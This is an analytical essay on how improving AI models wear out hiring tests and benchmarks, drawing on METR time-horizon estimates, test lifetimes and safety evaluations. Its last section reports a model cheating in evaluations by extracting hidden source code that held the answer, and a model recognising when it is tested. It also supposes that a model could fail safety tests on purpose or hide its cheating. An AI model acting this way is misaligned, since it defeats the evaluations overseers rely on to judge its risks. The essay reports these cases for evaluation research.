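Suppose 100 people apply and the company wants the best ten. The model scores M, and candidates may hand in its answer. Everyone who would score below M alone hands in the model's answer and scores M instead. If M is the median score, half the candidates get the same score, but the company can still identify the ten best because they are all in the other half. If M is at the 95th percentile, only five candidates beat it, and the other five of the best ten get the same score as 90 weaker candidates. If the company picks five of these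 95 at random, the expected number of top-ten candidates among those picks is only 0.26 (5 × 5/95).

| Model's position | Candidates who beat it | How many of the ten best the company hires, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 50 | 10 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 5 | 5.3 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1.8 |
| Above everyone | 0 | 1 |

A company that hires the top 10% of applicants loses nothing until the model passes the 90th percentile, but after that its selection soon becomes random. This is why Anthropic's take-home test could still identify the strongest candidates after Claude Opus 4 had outscored most of the others. A company that hires half of its applicants has this problem much earlier, when the model passes the median.

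The result changes if some candidates can steer the model to a score above M. If 20 of the 100 can do this, the company can rank them and hire the top ten, even when the model beats everyone who works alone. These may not be the ten it would have chosen before, because someone can be good at directing a model without being among the best programmers. If only four can do it, the company has to fill the other six places by chance.

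### Six possible rules

Employers can choose from at least six rules, and many combine several of them.

| Rule | Skill it measures | Enforcement problem | Fairness problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI and trust candidates | Unaided skill, if candidates obey | Nobody sees what candidates do at home | Honest candidates lose places to cheats | Very low |
| Ban AI and supervise, online or in person | Unaided skill under observation | Candidates can hide tools online, less easily in person | Travel is hard for some, and others work badly when watched | Staff time, perhaps travel |
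| Allow AI | Steering a model, or merely having access to one | Little to enforce, apart from help from other people | A better subscription can buy a better score | Low per candidate, but new models force redesigns |
| Watch candidates use AI | Directing a model and checking its work | Candidates could secretly use a stronger model | People who have practised with the tools do better | An interviewer's time and AI credits |
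| Discuss submitted work | Understanding of the solution | A model can coach candidates beforehand | Confident speakers do better | An engineer's time for each candidate |
| Pay for trial work | Most of the job, including teamwork | Few problems, if the team works alongside | People with jobs or children may not have the time | Days of pay and colleagues' time |

### Forbidding AI

A ban that everyone obeys restores the full ranking, but a few cheaters are enough to spoil it. In the example with the model at the 95th percentile, if 6% of the 95 candidates below it secretly submit its answer, about six people outscore every honest candidate in that group. They take all five remaining places, which shuts out the honest candidates between the 90th and 95th percentiles whom the company would have hired. The company then does about as badly as if everyone had used the model.

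ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports a Gartner survey in which 6% of 3,000 job seekers admitted to cheating in interviews. Some people who cheat won't admit it, and the rate for take-home coding tests could be quite different.

Anthropic's general rules rely mostly on trust. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the company asked applicants for every job not to use AI assistants, because it wanted to judge their interest in the company and their own communication skills. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), published that July, is less strict. Applicants may use Claude to prepare for interviews and to refine a first draft they wrote themselves, but they must do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

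Hume's test was an exception, and he kept it that way when colleagues suggested banning AI. He mentions that a ban is hard to enforce. He also reasoned that people still do vital work on his team with AI available, so he should be able to find a way for them to stand out under the same conditions. And he didn't yet want to accept that people beat models only on tasks longer than a few hours. These are good reasons to look for a test that allows AI, but they don't guarantee that one exists for every job.

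The best argument for a ban is that an unaided score doesn't go out of date when a new model comes out. If a company can enforce the ban and keep the questions from leaking, it can use the same test for years and compare candidates over that time. A ban also avoids penalising people who have never used AI tools. Michael Truell, co-founder of the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, gives this reason in Today Headline's *no AI in interviews and a 2-day project with the team*, a reprinted article from June 2025. Cursor allows only autocomplete in its first technical interviews. Truell says the company has hired excellent programmers with no experience of AI tools and would rather teach them on the job than miss them.

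Supervision makes a ban more credible. HCAMag's *Google opts for in-person interviews amid surge in AI-aided candidates* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one in-person round to check that candidates know the fundamentals. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, suggests that large companies may find it easier to bring back in-person interviews than to introduce new rules against cheating. According to ITC.ua, the share of employers asking for face-to-face interviews at one recruiting firm, Coda Search/Staffing, rose from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

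Supervised tests were common in the technology industry by October 2026, when the job platform ZipRecruiter surveyed 1,500 employers. In the information sector, which includes technology companies, 62.5% required a formal skills test with the first application. Tom's Hardware's *Claude est devenu trop fort* reports that about 70% of those employers had switched to supervised or in-person tests to limit AI use.

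### Whether unaided skill still matters

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI doesn't help if the skill being tested no longer matters. Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 that he had stopped giving coding interviews for his team because Claude is better than the candidates at such exercises. According to Infobae's *Anthropic eliminó las entrevistas de programación porque Claude resuelve mejor las pruebas* (2026), he used to find the interviews a weak but useful predictor of success, but now says his best builders succeed regardless of how well they do in them.

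But a manager mostly sees the people the company hired, and this hides much of a test's value. Suppose interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a company hires the top-scoring tenth. Among those hired, the correlation falls to about 0.23 because their scores differ little. The manager could easily conclude that the interview predicts almost nothing, even though it kept out many people who would have done badly. Rieseberg may still be right about his own team, but his impression is weak evidence about coding interviews in general.

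He admits he has no settled replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. A model can build a prototype too, so he would have to ask candidates about their choices to find out whether the prototype reflects their own taste. His decision applies only to his team, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's official rules haven't changed.

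### Requiring candidates to beat the model

Hume's colleagues also suggested passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude Code alone. There is a strong case for this rule, because it tests whether the employer gets more from the person and the model together than from the model alone. The employer doesn't have to look for hidden AI use, and when a new model comes out, they can run it on the test and raise the passing score without writing a new problem.

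Hume rejected the idea because he expected candidates to always be a step behind Claude. His worry was reasonable, but he doesn't report testing it. The best two-hour candidate, who roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 with help from an older model, might have done better with the newer one. The team could have found out with a small trial, giving the test and the new model to several engineers who didn't know the problem and counting how many clearly beat the model alone.

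The bar also has to allow for luck. If the height of the model's towers varies between runs with a standard deviation of five storeys, a candidate who runs the model ten times and submits the tallest tower gains about eight storeys on average without any skill. The company should run the model many times with the same tools that candidates have, and set the bar above its best results. Giving every candidate the same model and budget also keeps anyone from buying a higher score.

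Requiring candidates to improve on the model's score on this task may be too high a bar for a company with few applicants. If none of them does, the company still doesn't know whom to hire. Some of them might do well on longer projects, where people have time to understand what the model did.

### Watching candidates use AI

An interviewer who watches a candidate work can tell apart two people who hand in the same program. One may have checked the model's code and corrected its assumptions, while the other accepted the first answer.

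The design software company Canva has replaced its computer science interview for many engineering jobs with one where candidates are expected to use AI. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that AI tools had answered the company's old questions correctly within seconds and that policing their use was getting harder. The new questions are larger and less clearly defined. For example, a candidate might have to build a control system for take-offs and landings at a busy airport instead of programming the Game of Life, a well-known exercise. Some of Canva's engineers worried that interviews would become less rigorous. The company replied that candidates still have to understand the code and take responsibility for it.

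Hörnlund (2025), in *AI Interview Success*, describes how candidates use AI in the interviews he conducts at Canva. Weak candidates show off their prompting techniques and forget the task, rush to add as many features as possible, or leave nearly everything to the model. Strong candidates clarify the requirements first, use AI for routine parts and can defend each technical decision. He advises candidates to answer an interviewer's question with their own view before consulting the model.

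Canva also found that candidates with little AI experience often struggled, and Newton attributes this to a lack of judgement in guiding the model. These may be the same people Truell wants to hire and train. Which company is right depends on how quickly a good programmer can learn this judgement. Canva has reason to test for it before hiring if it takes years to learn, but if it takes a few weeks, the interview rejects good people for lacking something they could soon pick up. An employer could find out by hiring some strong programmers who have never used AI, training them for a month and giving them the AI interview again.

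Meta began developing a similar interview in 2025, as 404 Media first reported from internal messages. The company expected it to resemble the job more closely and, according to CIO Tech Outlook's *Meta Lets Candidates Use AI in Interviews, Reflects SV Trend*, to make cheating with language models less effective. But if the assistant Meta provides is much weaker than the best public model, candidates can still gain by secretly using the better one.

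Google now tests fundamentals in person and is also trying out interviews in which candidates use AI. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) describes a pilot that started with some junior and mid-level jobs in the US. Candidates read, debug and optimise existing code, and interviewers grade how they write prompts, check the output and find errors, according to Moneywise. In October, *Google разрешила использовать ИИ на технических собеседованиях* (2026), a Russian report based on documents seen by Business Insider, added that the new formats had spread to a large part of the company, although Google still called them a pilot. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, allows AI in interviews for certain jobs, tells candidates in advance, and bans it in all other live coding tests.

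Employers still differ a lot in how they handle AI in interviews. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, in which 34% of hiring leaders did not allow AI in interviews and assessments.

Newton claims that Canva's new interviews give strong predictive signals about candidates but publishes no figures, so it is unclear whether these interviews predict performance better than the old ones. Canva could find out by giving the same candidates both interviews, hiring some who did well in only one, and comparing the scores with their later performance.

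### Discussing the work or trying out the job

Discussing a take-home test afterwards takes less of an interviewer's time than watching the whole test. Jenney (2026) interviewed candidates for an AI startup that allowed unlimited AI in its technical challenge, and argues in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* that interviews now test critical thinking more than whether someone finishes the task. Candidates who only pasted in the model's answer may be unable to explain why it works.

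Catching candidates who can't explain their answer isn't enough to find the best people. In the example with the model at the 95th percentile, 95 candidates submit its answer. If 19 of them can't explain it and the company rejects them, 76 remain for the last five places. If the company chooses among these at random, it finds on average 0.33 of the five people it wants, compared with 0.26 without the rejections. Interviewers therefore have to ask questions that separate good candidates from very good ones, such as how they would change the solution if the chip had half the memory. A model can prepare candidates for the obvious questions, so the follow-up should depend on what they have just said.

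Some companies combine observation and discussion. IT Brew's *How to test IT job candidates in the era of AI* describes how Larridin, a software company, gives candidates $100 or $200 in AI credits and 90 minutes to work on a problem. They may ask questions as they work, and afterwards they explain their choices. If the games company did this with all 60 of its applicants, it would need 90 hours to watch them and $6,000 to $12,000 for credits. It could save most of that by using the take-home test to choose 15 people to watch.

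Trial work is closer to the job than an interview is. Cursor invites its final candidates to the office for two days, where they build something real with the team, eat with them and present the result. Truell also sees the visit as a test of interest, since people who are applying to many companies are less likely to come. But it will also put off people who can't leave a job or children for two days, however interested they are. Paying candidates makes a trial easier for some of them. The chief technology officer of Strider, a company that helps others hire developers, told IT Brew that clients had become more willing to pay for trials, which used to be uncommon.

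### What happened to cover letters

Job applications went through the same change a few years earlier. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, which spans the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it was tailored to the job. They also measured how long freelancers took to apply after opening a job post.

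Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 price cut. Employers had good reason to value such letters, because tailoring one took time and freelancers who spent more time on an application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the freelancing site introduced a tool that writes the letter with one click. Its letters scored an average of 11.9 in 2024, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. By then, a higher-scoring letter helped only as much as a $15 price cut, and its score no longer predicted a five-star rating.

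The time spent on an application still predicted a good rating almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter. This supports watching candidates work, because an interviewer can then see effort and judgement that the finished product no longer shows.

The candidates in the earlier example all ended up with the same score, but the letters' scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6. Even so, the differences were of little use for judging the freelancers. An employer therefore can't assume that a test works because candidates still get a wide range of scores.

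Galdin and Silbert also used a statistical model of the market before ChatGPT to simulate hiring if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%, as freelancers competed more on price. The simulation may overstate the loss for an ordinary employer, which can interview people. On Freelancer.com, the other information about freelancers, such as their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

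*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly. Candidates who do their own work can therefore benefit from being known for it, but only if the employer can tell which work is theirs.

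### The person, the model or the pair

Before setting rules on AI, a designer has to decide whether the test should measure the person, the model or the two together. Suppose the model builds 100 storeys on its own in the tower test. Two candidates each take the test twice, once without the model and once with it.

| Candidate | Alone | With the model | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
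| A | 90 storeys | 108 storeys | 8 storeys |
| B | 60 storeys | 125 storeys | 25 storeys |

Suppose candidate A ranks first on a test without AI, and candidate B ranks first when AI is allowed. Neither ranking is wrong, because the company should prefer A for work on a secure system where nobody may use AI, and B for a team that uses AI all day.

The same decision matters for benchmarks that include people. To measure people alone, the designer has to supervise them, because participants who are paid for good results have the same reason as job candidates to use a model in secret. To measure a model alone, the designer has to keep human hints out or give every model the same ones. To measure people working with a model, the designer has to give everyone the same version and some time to practise with it. Otherwise someone tested in October may outscore someone tested in March only because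 a new model came out in the summer.

A human baseline should also state which AI tools people used, because beating people who had last year's model is different from beating people working alone. To measure how much a model helps people, the designer should give it to a random half of the participants. If participants choose for themselves, those who choose the model may already be better or worse at the task than the rest.

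## Planning for replacement: expected life, retirement, and safety decisions in the meantime

Good rules on the use of AI can keep a test useful for longer, but models keep improving, so designers should estimate a test's useful life before paying to build it. A rough estimate is enough to decide how long the tasks need to be and when to start on the next test.

### Estimating a test's life

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The length at which a model has a 50% chance of success is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty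 of the tasks a model can do, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

If the horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Models solve half of the tasks that take people T hours once the horizon reaches T, so

months until models solve half the tasks = d × log2(T/H)

The logarithm counts the doublings between H and T. If the tasks take people 16 hours and the horizon is 2 hours, the horizon has to double three times. At one doubling every four months, that takes 12 months. A team that spends six months building the test has six months left to use it.

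A test's expected life depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months, from METR's November update.

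| Doubling time | Until models solve half the 16-hour tasks | Left after six months of building |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 89 days | 8.8 months | 2.8 months |

By the same rule, a test that takes six months to build and should then be useful for a year needs tasks that are H × 2^(18/d) hours long, or about 45 hours when d is four months. In that case, doubling the task length adds only four months of use, and longer tasks usually take longer to build. Finishing the test three months sooner adds three months of use.

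A horizon of two hours is long out of date. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a test that takes six months to build and should then last a year needs tasks of 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. At $100 an hour, one person's attempt at one task would cost $128,000. For software tasks that a computer can grade, lengthening the tasks is no longer a realistic way to get a year of use. The designer has to find work on which models have a much shorter horizon.

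### When the halfway point is too late

A benchmark for ranking models can still be useful after models solve half of it, while a hiring test can fail well before that. How quickly scores rise depends on the shape of METR's curve. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, the chance of success works out as

chance = H / (H + T)

The table applies this to the 16-hour tasks, with a doubling every four months.

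| Months from now | Horizon | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 11% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 20% |
| 12 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 20 | 64 hours | 80% |
| 29 | about 300 hours | 95% |

A benchmark finished in month 6 could rank models until at least month 20. But if the same tasks were used as a hiring test, a candidate who could run the model ten times would be very likely to succeed when each attempt had a 20% chance. The test would therefore fail in month 4, two months before the team finished it.

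Ten attempts often help less than this, because a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Repeated attempts help only with that last group. An employer whose test is a single task should therefore run the model on it many times instead of relying on an average over other tasks.

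### Where the estimate goes wrong

Only the ratio of T to H matters, so a horizon that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that shifts the predicted date by almost five months.

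Some of this error cancels if the designer times people the way METR does. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, both T and H would be twice as large and the ratio would stay the same. The error doesn't cancel when designers time themselves, because they already know the project, while METR's testers come to it with no previous knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. If a designer who knows the code needs four hours for a task that takes a newcomer 16, the rule gives four months instead of 12.

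The horizon also has to come from the field the test covers. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where models have to read a screen. If horizons for visual computer use also double every four months, a test in that field would last 21 to 27 months longer than a software test with tasks of the same length. The same note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

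METR has had too few long tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. By January 2026 it had increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But according to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or longer, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

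In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would take to do them, so the working-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones.

Tests built on realistic work may also last longer than the rule predicts. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate the length of the research tasks that models complete inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. That implies a horizon of about three hours rather than forty, which supports Naam on the size of the gap.

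In OpenAI's figures, agents also scored higher on tasks of four to eight hours in October (35%) than on tasks of two to four hours in March (23%), so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. If a company's own tasks are as messy as OpenAI's, starting from a horizon of three hours instead of forty adds more than a year to the test's predicted life. But messy tasks are harder to grade, and the test loses that extra life if the designer tidies them up so that a computer can check them.

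### How long tests have lasted

Recorded lifetimes are a useful check on the rule. The table uses the best evidence available for each test, so the end points aren't strictly comparable.

| Test | Start | End | Life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024, when scores began to rise quickly | about 5 years | ARC Prize |
| Anthropic's hiring test, version 1 | Around the start of 2024 | May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 beat nearly all candidates | about a year and a half | Hume |
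| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it | 18 months | Latent Space |
| Anthropic's hiring test, version 2 | After May 2025 | Before November 2025 | several months | Hume |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra at 98% | 14 months | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Pro | Best score 23.3% | Best score 80.3% | 8 months | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, in one of two harnesses | under 6 months | ARC Prize |

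The newer tests mostly had shorter lives, but these are well-known cases and not a random sample. Tests that nobody tried to beat don't appear in such a list.

SWE-bench Verified fits the planning rule fairly well. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that an expert would need less than an hour for about 90% of its tasks. In early 2025 the best models passed 40% to 52% of the benchmark, and METR measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3 that year. Under the rule, models would have reached 50% somewhat earlier, but flawed tasks held their scores down.

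Scores on other benchmarks rose faster than the rule predicts. Under the formula H / (H + T), the odds of success double each time the horizon doubles. On SWE-bench Pro, the eight-month rise in the table multiplied the odds by 13, or almost four doublings. On FrontierMath Tier 4, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. The two models were released seven months apart, and the increase equals about six doublings.

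One possible reason is that the tasks in these benchmarks are similar in difficulty, which makes scores rise steeply. Developers also compete on famous benchmarks, and models could pass some broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The designer of a public benchmark should therefore treat the rule's estimate as optimistic and compare it with how quickly a similar benchmark was saturated.

Forecasters have also had trouble keeping up with progress. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, one forecaster predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The earlier trend implied slightly less than 20. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the same forecaster judged the prediction much too conservative. If the figure of a working week (40 hours) is right, the horizon had passed 24 hours by November. Because 40 hours is three quarters of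 a doubling above 24, a designer who had planned with that forecast would have been wrong by only about three months.

The doubling time may be getting shorter. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate includes unreleased models, and the case for a recent acceleration is weaker without them. Still, a careful designer would also try the rule with a doubling every two months. At that rate, models would solve half of the 16-hour tasks on the day the team finished building the test.

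### Retiring a test and keeping its tasks

A test needs an owner, because someone has to rerun it on new models, repair it and decide when to stop using it. Anthropic tried several arrangements for its internal tests and found that it worked best to have a dedicated team maintain the shared software while product teams and experts in each field wrote most of the tasks and ran the tests themselves. A small company can give the whole job to one person if that person has time.

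A benchmark's owner should write the retirement rule before the first results come in. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the start when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Otherwise, people can disagree for months about whether it is saturated. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original creators would have called SWE-bench Verified saturated only at 87% to 95%, while OpenAI abandoned it when the best models scored about 80%. Watkins thought that, without contamination, models might already have reached the real ceiling.

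The owner of a benchmark with a few hundred tasks could stop ranking models when the gap between the first and fifth is below 2.7 standard errors for two major releases in a row. A second trigger could be finding, on inspection, that more than half of the best model's failures come from flawed tasks. A fixed percentage score is a poor trigger because nobody knows at launch how many tasks are flawed. For a hiring test, the owner can run each new model with the tools that candidates have and retire the test when a model reaches the lowest score at which the company would hire someone.

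The successor has to be ready by then. If it takes b months to build and the two tests should overlap for o months, the owner should start when the horizon reaches

T / 2^((b + o)/d)

In the example with 16-hour tasks, six months of building and a two-month overlap give a horizon of four hours. Models reach that horizon in month 4, before the first test is finished. A team in this position needs to build tests continuously to avoid gaps between them. An employer can also keep a second test in reserve, after trying it out on a few colleagues and showing it to nobody else, and check it against each new model.

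The old and new tests should overlap, starting before the old one saturates. During the overlap, the owner runs at least two strong models on both tests to link their scores. Employers can ask some of their own staff to take both tests, since they usually can't ask candidates to take two long ones.

After that, the old tasks can be used to check whether a new version of a model has lost an old ability. Anthropic describes how tasks that a model reliably passes "graduate" to a regression suite, a set of tests for this purpose. Descript, which makes video editing software, regularly runs one set of tests to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

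Even a good model will occasionally fail a task in such a suite. If the suite has 100 tasks and the model passes each 99% of the time, one failure per run is normal, but four or more will occur by chance in only about 2% of runs. Four failures are therefore a reasonable threshold for investigating. Rerunning the previous version of the model on the same day helps to find the cause. If that version now fails the same tasks, the test environment has probably changed.

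The suite should include cases where the model should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A suite with only the first kind would not catch a new version that searched the web for everything.

### What a passed test leaves open

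A programmer might reject code that passes a benchmark. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches written by AI. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automatic checks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

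Reviewers also disagree about human work, so METR mixed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years earlier, in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these repairs. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic checks. For a model that passes 60 of 100 tasks, this gap means maintainers would accept about 25 of its patches, compared with 68 of the human ones. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported bug at all. The gap was about as large when METR counted as accepted any patch that the maintainers considered more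 than 80% of the way there.

The result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic checks. METR found an exception in only one of the 27 tasks it examined, though OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that wrongly rejected patches are more common among the tasks that strong models fail.

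METR also found signs that the maintainers' ratings were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. That evidence is weak, because the difference was much smaller when METR included only models that were the best when released.

A team that retires a saturated benchmark can find out what to test next by having experienced colleagues review solutions that passed. It can mix 50 of the model's passing solutions with some good human ones and ask the colleagues which they would accept. If the colleagues reject many of the model's solutions for poor style, the team can test code quality next. If they reject the human solutions as often, their standards vary too much for their decisions to serve as a grader.

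### When a safety test no longer rules anything out

Developers also use tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people. If the model fails despite good elicitation, the developer can argue that it doesn't need the strictest safeguards. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the test usually covers only part of what an attacker or a researcher has to do. The developer then has to decide from other evidence whether the model needs those safeguards.

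A test can stop being reassuring long before the model solves half the tasks. An attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at a task that the model solves in 5% of attempts, if the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success. By the formula above, the model's success rate falls below 5% only on tasks more than 19 times as long as its horizon, which is 760 hours of human work for a model with a 40-hour horizon.

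METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little we can conclude from a number at this stage. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended mostly on how METR (2026) counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
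|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest of the three values are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR considered none of them reliable. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It therefore judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

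This was a reasonable use of expert judgement, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which a safety test should detect. The other scores came from OpenAI, the company under review, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that they changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

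Giving experts more access improves their evidence, but others may still be unable to check it. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that AI had doubled the pace of research, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

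Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks that Anthropic has probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The range of estimates matters for that decision, because her view would be hard to defend if the speed-up were 1.3 times but hard to deny if it were three times. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, had given lower figures than METR's shortly before: 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A developer that judges the danger only from its published models can therefore recognize it too late.

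Staff surveys are quick, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Asking about trade-offs may encourage more careful answers, but these trade-offs were hypothetical.

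Trials with people can correct such impressions. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised METR and other experts. But trials take time. If a trial takes six months from recruitment to publication and horizons double every four months, the best model at the end has almost three times the horizon of the model in the trial. A finding of little danger may therefore be out of date by the time the developer has to decide. A trial that finds a real danger remains useful, because later models are unlikely to be less capable.

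Developers can also measure their own work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Unlike a single benchmark score, this breakdown shows where people are still needed. The figures cover real work, but OpenAI chooses and estimates them itself. Researchers' choices about what to delegate may also distort them, because giving an agent harder tasks as it improves will lower its success rate. Spending is even harder to interpret. The median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month, but the increase doesn't show how much more research got done.

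When such evidence is inconclusive, a developer can apply the safeguards as a precaution, as if the ability were confirmed. This avoids waiting for proof, but it restricts legitimate users, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to define the ability more narrowly. Models can also reach the top of a developer's risk scale. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a system card in which OpenAI places both models at Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level. A later model could be far more capable at hacking and still get the same label, so OpenAI would need other measures to decide whether its safeguards were still strong enough.

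The same card rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model OpenAI has released at that level. It also reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. This weakens the evidence from tests that models still fail, because a model that recognises a safety test could fail it on purpose. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose open cheating was at least easy to detect. If a later model shows much less cheating, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide it.

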